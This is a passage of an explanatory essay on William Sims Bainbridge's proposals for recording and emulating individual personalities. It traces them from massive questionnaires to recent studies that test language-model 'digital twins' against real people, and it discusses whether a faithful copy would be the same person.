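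This may help explain why the regions differed so little. Bainbridge converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and compared five states and two larger regions. Between the Mountain states and the group consisting of Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, the largest gap on any of the ten phrases was 4.4 points. For liking gospel music very much, the 1993 General Social Survey showed a gap of 20 percentage points between the same two regions. (Bainbridge introduced the personality figures as "good" ratings, but they match the self-ratings. "Worry about things", for example, is between 67 and 72 in every area, and the overall self-rating of 5.8 converts to 69, whereas the "good" rating of 4.9 converts to 56.)

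The comparison exaggerates the difference between personality and music, because average ratings usually vary less between regions than the share of people who choose the most enthusiastic answer. Bainbridge also acknowledged that his sample was rather small for comparing states and that other researchers had found regional differences in personality.

His other explanation, which is more troubling for personality capture, is that people may adjust the meaning of a phrase to fit their surroundings. "Frequent mood swings" might mean once a day in one place and once a week in another. If so, two people with the same rating may behave very differently, and someone building an emulation would not know how often its mood should change.

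Apart from location, all the app's data came from what people said about themselves. In 2023 Bainbridge wrote that complete validity might also require observing behavior in several real-world settings. *The Personality Panorama*, by others in the field, goes further. It distinguishes data on behavior, data on life outcomes, reports by other people and self-reports, and calls on personality psychologists to move away from self-report questionnaires and give priority to behavior.

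Bainbridge also proposed turning the phrases into prompts for memories, such as "Recall a time when you found it difficult to get down to work." A respondent with no such memory could skip the prompt. The answers would still be self-reports, but a story about a particular morning shows much more clearly what the person means by difficulty than a 4 on a scale of 8 does.

### Thousands of items, a few for each person

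The phone survey had many more respondents than the modules but far fewer items. Personality psychologists have tried to get large numbers of both. *Web and phone based data collection using planned missing designs*, by Revelle, Condon and colleagues, mentions a community sample of nearly 800 people, recruited by Goldberg, who answered several thousand items over several years. Other people besides Bainbridge are therefore willing to answer questions on this scale, at least when the work is spread out.

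Volunteers on the web usually stop after 40 to 75 items. Revelle and colleagues therefore use a method called Synthetic Aperture Personality Assessment, named after the way astronomers combine several radio telescopes into one large instrument. The pool has about 4,400 items, more than half of them from Goldberg's public-domain collection, and visitors to the website get random sets of 25 until they decide to stop. If 10,000 people each answer a random 50 items from a pool of 500, each item gets about 1,000 answers. About one person in a hundred sees any given pair of items, so each pair gets about 100 joint answers, and the researchers can estimate how all 500 items correlate. In practice they wait until they have 500 to 1,000 answers for each pair.

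About 45,000 people a year took part. They were younger, better educated and more often female than the US population, so this method does not solve the problem of volunteer bias. Revelle and colleagues also acknowledge that it measures each individual imprecisely, which makes it a poor substitute for a personal archive.

A program could shorten the questionnaire by using the correlations between answers to guess 450 of a person's answers from the other 50, and then asking only the questions where its guess was uncertain. These guesses would be good only where the person followed the usual pattern, and Bainbridge wanted long questionnaires partly to find where people depart from it. The shortened questionnaire would need some extra questions, chosen at random, to catch such departures.

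### Agents calibrated to a person

Bainbridge also intended the phone data for emulation. He presented the first 3,267 responses again in "Whole-Personality Emulation", a 2012 article in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. It appeared in a special issue on mind uploading, edited by Ben Goertzel according to a LessWrong discussion of the article. The article followed Rothblatt's proposal for testing such software against the original person. Bainbridge described the survey as an example of personality capture "suitable for later emulation inside a virtual world". The emulation would consist of artificial intelligence agents (software characters that act without a human player) "calibrated to match the personality profiles of specific people".

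Calibrating an agent means adjusting the numbers in its program until its behavior fits the person's profile. For example, the program for a tavern keeper in an online game might include a probability of greeting strangers. A designer could set it at 90 percent for someone who gave "make friends easily" an 8 and at 20 percent for someone who gave it a 2. But these percentages are guesses, because the questionnaire does not measure how people with either rating behave in a tavern. A researcher would have to watch people with known ratings meet strangers and then work out how the ratings relate to their behavior. The 100 phrases also do not cover memories or opinions, so they give the designer nothing for the tavern keeper to talk about.

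One possible check is to have the finished agent fill in the same questionnaire. An agent that only looked up the stored ratings would get a perfect score, so this test too would need situations that were left out of the calibration.

Nobody is known to have built an agent from a respondent's answers and compared it with that respondent. Two years later, Bainbridge still wrote about such agents hypothetically in *Unraveling Religion*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). His sister Barbara had died in a house fire in 1965. If she had completed extensive questionnaires, he wrote, artificial intelligence could emulate her as a character in *Lord of the Rings Online*, perhaps one who serves refreshments in the tavern.

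Bainbridge operated the characters himself. He played eleven deceased relatives in online games, including an uncle as a priest in *World of Warcraft* and his sister as a lute player. He called this symbolic revival. It is not evidence for emulation, because the characters' behavior comes from the living player's memory and imagination, though it may well be a moving way to remember someone. One of the relatives was a great-aunt who died in 1870 at the age of one, so she had no adult personality to record. In *Death and Transfiguration*, a later IEET essay, he still expected computers to take over much of this work only as the technology advanced.

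### *Personality Capture and Emulation*

Springer published Bainbridge's *Personality Capture and Emulation* in November 2013, with a 2014 copyright date. According to the publisher's description (Bainbridge, 2013), the preservation and simulation of personalities had become "a solid field of research", with many pilot studies and programming projects that others could build on. The publisher also promised "progressively higher levels of fidelity", the same gradual approach that Bainbridge had recommended in 2006.

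The contents page of *Personality Capture and Emulation* lists eight chapters:

1. Background
2. Massive Questionnaires
3. Mobile and Ubiquitous Capture
4. Recommender Systems
5. Cognitive Abilities
6. Autobiographical Memories
7. Text Analysis
8. Virtual Worlds

The 213-page book ends with an appendix on ten programs for capture and analysis and a glossary. In *Unraveling Religion*, Bainbridge explained that much of the 2014 book's data came from these ten Windows programs, which contain 40,000 questions and are free for anyone to download. He also said the 2014 book has many examples of personality capture and a few of how emulation of a dead person "could be accomplished".

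The chapter "Recommender Systems" deals with the programs that online shops use to predict what a customer will like. In its abstract, Bainbridge wrote that these programs are well prepared to emulate an individual's preferences, but only for the kinds of products they cover. He wanted to combine them with social scientists' questionnaires in a new discipline, "cultural science". In his pilot studies, he used Netflix data to sort movies into culturally meaningful categories, and connected college students' preferences for academic subjects with their gender and politics. Other pilot studies covered food, fiction and the extent to which friends share tastes.

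Bainbridge used the Netflix data again in 2023. Among people who had rated both films in a pair, ratings of the first *Star Trek* movie correlated at 0.30 with ratings of *Johnny Mnemonic*, a film about a courier with data stored in his head, but at only 0.16 with ratings of *Star Wars*. If someone loved *Johnny Mnemonic*, a recommender should therefore predict a slightly higher rating for *Star Trek*. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation, so a good prediction needs ratings of many films.

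The program also does not require an explanation of why two films are correlated. The film most closely correlated with *The Matrix* was again *Johnny Mnemonic*, and Bainbridge suspected that this might be because Keanu Reeves stars in both. The lack of an explanation is a weakness if the aim is to reproduce a person who can explain his or her tastes. But a researcher can easily check a predicted rating against the real one, so taste in movies is one of the easiest parts of a personality to use for testing an emulation. The pilot studies described in the abstract, however, are about patterns in culture and do not include such a test on individuals.

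The publisher's description of the book gives two possible ultimate purposes for personality capture and doesn't choose between them. A person's personality may transfer to a machine at death and continue to live, or people may come to see themselves as parts of a larger society and culture, whose information systems give them "collective immortality" after they die as individuals.

Individual transfer requires much more evidence than collective immortality. It needs an emulation faithful to one particular person, and Bainbridge had not yet tested any. Collective immortality might need only an archive where later generations can look up what people believed and enjoyed, and his programs could already contribute to one. But libraries have long offered something similar, and few people who fear death would consider it survival. In 2023 Bainbridge tried to combine the two goals by calling for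 a lasting culture that would preserve its members' memories and also turn them into artificial intelligence able to live outside the body.

*Personality Capture and Emulation* seems to have received no published reviews. Altmetric's public page for the book, which shows only some of its online attention, lists six readers on Mendeley, a service researchers use to organize references. Two were in psychology and one was in computer science.

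## Testing whether a record can reproduce a person, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 Martine Rothblatt, who had supported Bainbridge's phone survey, proposed a way to compare an emulation with a real person, which Bainbridge had not done. The proposal appeared in "The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment", which Bainbridge quoted in 2023. Expert psychologists would assess a person's consciousness by reviewing that person's digitized interactions. They would also interview software that draws on a database of the same interactions, so that the two assessments could be compared. Rothblatt expected the test to take several decades.

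If the assessments agreed, the software would at least behave like that person in an interview. But the psychologists would be judging the person from the same records the software can quote, so they too would need to ask about some records left out of the database. The test would also need a second program, built from a similar person's records, because a psychologist's description of one cheerful but anxious retired teacher may fit many others.

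Even perfect agreement would not prove that the software is conscious. The psychologists would have only its words as evidence, and a program that imitates fear can use the same words as a person who feels it.

### Memories for a chatbot

In 2023, when chatbots had become much more capable, Bainbridge proposed a new kind of record for them. A person would write or dictate memories of a few dozen episodes from their life. Some of the prompts would be based on the Big Five personality traits, and the person could add other memories that were important to them. Developers would then use the whole text to build a chatbot that could also discuss wider themes.

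His family's travel books show how memories can record mixed feelings that a single rating of Chinese society from 1 to 8 could not. His great-grandmother Lucy Seaman Bainbridge toured American missions in Asia in 1879 and 1880, and the binding of women's feet in China outraged her. But she was grateful to the strangers who helped her one evening in Peking, when her saddle gave way and she fell into the street. An old man sent for water and a woman fanned her. She later asked what more a crowd of ordinary Americans would have done for a Chinese traveler.

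A few dozen episodes leave out most of a person's life, so the chatbot would have to answer questions about the rest by extrapolating from those episodes or using what people in general say.

Bainbridge credited Janet Kolodner, a computer scientist who later worked at the National Science Foundation while he was there, with an early prototype of personality capture and emulation. Her program CYRUS, the subject of a 1983 article in *Cognitive Science*, stored episodes in the lives of two US secretaries of state, Cyrus Vance and Edmund Muskie, and answered questions about them in English. It grew out of her doctoral thesis at Yale. *Retrieval and Organizational Strategies in Conceptual Memory* (Kolodner 1980) gives a sample question: when did Vance last see an oil field in the Middle East? People answer such a question by thinking of occasions on which they might have seen an oil field, such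 as an official trip to an oil-producing country, and searching their memories of those occasions, because they don't keep a mental list of oil fields. CYRUS worked on the same principle. It filed each new event by what distinguished it from similar ones and updated its general knowledge of such events.

CYRUS modeled memory more than personality. It received events from FRUMP, a program that summarized news stories, so it contained only what reporters knew about Vance, not what he privately remembered or felt.

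### Agents built from interviews

Large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, made it practical to build copies of many people and check them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and views on current issues, for about two hours each. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, about the length of forty short written memories. The study therefore comes close to testing Bainbridge's chatbot proposal, although that was not its purpose.

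The researchers gave a language model each participant's full transcript and told it to imitate that person. The participants and the agents imitating them then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey. The participants answered again two weeks later, because people's answers are not fully consistent and it would be unfair to expect an agent to match a person's answers more closely than that person could.

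When participants retook the survey, they repeated 81.25 percent of their original answers, or about 144 out of 177. Agents based on two-hour interviews matched 68.85 percent of the original answers, or about 122. Dividing 122 by 144 gives 0.85, the study's best-known result. Agents given only a few demographic facts scored 0.71, which corresponds to about 102 matching answers, twenty fewer than the interview-based agents.

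Random answers would match 27 percent of the time and score 0.33, so this result does not mean that the agent reproduces 85 percent of a person. On a scale where the demographic agent is at 0 and the person's own repeated answers are at 100, the interview agent is at about 47. A program can also score higher than the person's repeated answers. Someone who randomly says yes to a question seven times out of ten repeats his own answer only 58 percent of the time, but a program that always says yes matches him 70 percent of the time.

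Park and colleagues also built agents for 100 of the participants from their questionnaire answers and choices in economic games. These agents scored 0.76 on the General Social Survey, while interview-based agents scored 0.79 even with 80 percent of the interview removed. These 2024 results suggest that a two-hour interview was more useful than a questionnaire for building the agents.

### Twins built from 500 answers

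A public dataset soon allowed a closer test of Bainbridge's own method. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions, which they answered over four rounds in an average of 2.42 hours. Personality tests supplied 279 of the questions, and the others covered demographics, cognitive abilities, economic preferences, behavioral experiments and pricing. A "digital twin" is a language model given one person's answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from existing socio-economic surveys, gives the accuracy of the Twin-2K-500 twins as about 0.72, or 0.88 when divided by the participants' own consistency.

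Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave the twins a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Toubia was a coauthor, so this was not a hostile review. The team invited the original participants back for nineteen new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and compared each person's answers with the twin's. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

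| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all the accuracy comes from general patterns the language model has learned about how people answer. Adding the other 486 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Those answers did help the twins rank people, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation.

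A model can get better at ranking people without predicting their answers more accurately. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given the full record, it might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person.

The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins also scored higher than those people on questions with right answers and expressed more trust in others. They were more accurate for people who were educated, well-off or politically moderate. A family that consulted such a twin might find it milder, more knowledgeable and more ordinary than their relative.

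Each full record ran to about 128,000 characters, but a summary one-tenth as long, which replaced individual personality answers with percentile scores, worked about equally well. This result is discouraging for a method based on very large questionnaires. However, it may partly reflect how language models use long records, so it does not show that the discarded details were worthless.

### Where the results disagree

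In late 2026 Park and colleagues published a retitled revision of their paper that used a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues had objected that nobody outside the project could tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. The revision dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions.

| What the model received | Survey answers matched | Divided by the person's own repeat |
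|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own repeat | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Questionnaires had caught up with interviews. The newer model may be one reason, but the test had also become easier for questionnaires. In 2024 the researchers hid all of a person's answers in the same category as the question being asked. In the revision they hid only the answers to the questions being asked, so an agent could use answers on closely related subjects. This is a reasonable test for Bainbridge's purposes, because an emulation could use related answers in the same way. It is also close to the hold-out test that would have suited the ANNE ratings.

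The revised agents were also more individual than the twins. Agents with both kinds of record agreed more often with the person they were modeled on (73 percent) than with a generic agent (64 percent). Agents with only demographic facts agreed more often with a generic agent (75 percent) than with the person they were modeled on (61 percent).

Better models are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. The choice of questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes, and the agents' records already contained a great deal about each person's attitudes. The nineteen new studies often put people in situations unlike anything in their record.

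The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues compared people with one another on each outcome, whereas the 2024 interview study compared each person's answers across questions. The second method can produce a high correlation for an agent that only reproduces the typical pattern of answers. In the revised paper, agents given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 on the Big Five, but their average error was as large as if they had given everyone the sample's average scores.

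The studies largely agree that what people said about themselves did not improve predictions of their choices in economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. The average error was 0.29 of the scale for agents with survey answers, 0.27 for agents with only demographic facts, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.21.

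(Three of the interview study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people. The original analyses came before the company, and the revision came after it.)

None of these teams set out to test Bainbridge's modules, which have many more items than Twin-2K-500 and ask for two ratings of each. With 22,000 items, an emulation would more often find a recorded answer close to a new question, and the revised interview study suggests this helps. An experimenter could give a model 500, 5,000 and then all 22,000 of one person's rated items and see whether its predictions keep improving. The game results suggest such an experiment should include behavior as well as opinions.

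### Likeness to a person over time

Matching survey answers is only one kind of likeness. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet 2026) distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from likeness to human beings in general. Language models already do well at general likeness. In one experiment that Brunet cites, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human more than 70 percent of the time when it played a persona. An invented character can pass that test, so passing it is no evidence that a chatbot resembles a particular person.

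Brunet regards the 2024 interview study as the strongest evidence on fidelity to a particular person, but says it covers only recorded answers. Brunet knows of no study in which judges interacted with a copy for weeks or months to see when they would notice a difference, and proposes experiments lasting from ten minutes to six months, with strangers, colleagues and close relations as judges. Brunet cites neither Bainbridge nor Rothblatt, but the proposal points to a weakness in Rothblatt's test, which is that a psychologist who never met the person may miss a difference that a spouse would notice immediately.

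Over a long period, it also becomes unclear what to compare the copy with, because the person and the copy have different experiences from the first day and should gradually diverge. Brunet draws an analogy with weather forecasting, where the climate is predictable even though the weather on a distant day is not, and says a good copy should show the "same climate, different weather". It should respond to its own circumstances as the person might have, but it need not do what the person did six months later.

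A single round of questionnaires cannot meet this standard because it does not record how someone changes. The ANNE respondent's ratings had apparently shifted within two years, and a faithful copy would need to shift in a similar way. If a person repeated the same items every few years, perhaps at the yearly check-ups Bainbridge wanted, the archive would contain at least some of that information. Researchers would have to test the method on living people first, because nobody can make further comparisons after the person dies.

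Brunet's further criterion, individuality, is whether a system has a life of its own with consequences it cannot escape. An operator can restore a chatbot to yesterday's version after a quarrel. Brunet conjectures that if a copy has the information that it can be restored and acts on it, people who know it well will eventually notice that it lacks the caution and commitment of someone who has to live with what they have said. The conjecture is plausible but untested, and it fails if software can easily imitate that caution and commitment.

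### Whether a faithful copy would be the same person

Rothblatt thought the 2012 experiment could decide whether "the software-based mind is a technoimmortalized continuation of the predecessor's identity". Many supporters of mind uploading hold that a person is a pattern of memories and mental functions that could continue in a different material. On this view, sufficiently close agreement between the person and the software would be evidence that the person had survived.

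Copying is a problem for this view. Two computers could run the same file, and both programs would pass the test. They would soon have different experiences and become two individuals, so they could not both be the person who made the record. A program could also pass the test while that person was still alive, and few people would then agree to die because they had already survived as a program.

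Bamford and Danaher (2017) argue in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* that personal identity is largely a social construct. Their main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists recognize a child as the reincarnation of the previous Dalai Lama, whose disciples then raise the child in his traditions. The child learns to think of himself as the same person, and the community's belief gives him the same position. If family and society accepted an emulation as the person who had died, it could acquire that person's identity in much the same way.

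One of the two authors holds that only social conditions ultimately matter and that there is no objective truth about which body has which identity. The other suspects that this leaves something out, and imagines a hermit who has lived alone since birth. The hermit would surely have some identity, though a much poorer one than people who hope for survival have in mind.

Bamford and Danaher's argument is convincing for marriages, property and jobs, which depend on what other people recognize. It is much less convincing for someone about to die who wants to know whether they will experience anything afterward. A community can teach a copy to believe that it is the dead person, but the belief could be false. Bamford and Danaher also point out that supporters of such transfers could promote the idea to the public instead of improving the technology. If promotion were enough, the same program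 could be the dead person in one town and someone else in another.

Unlike the language-model researchers, Bamford and Danaher discuss Bainbridge directly. They group him with Rothblatt as a proponent of "top-down" reconstruction, which imposes recorded behavior on a generic robot or program. They leave open whether this or brain scanning would convince more people. In their view, friends and relatives hold part of a person's identity in their memories, so an archive would need their recollections too. This complicates Bainbridge's principle that a person's own idea of the self should guide capture.

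Questionnaires may be quite well suited to recording what relatives care about in a person. Brunet cites a study of 248 caregivers of patients with neurodegenerative disease, in which the loss of moral traits, more than the loss of memory, made patients seem like different people. Bainbridge's modules record moral opinions in great detail but show much less about how a person acts on those opinions.

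The delay is a more serious problem for Bainbridge's plan to record people now and emulate them later. Bamford and Danaher argue that a transfer is more credible when there is little or no gap in time between the person and the replacement. During a long gap, society changes and relationships lapse. If emulation takes many decades to develop, there may be no one left who knew the respondent and could recognize the result.
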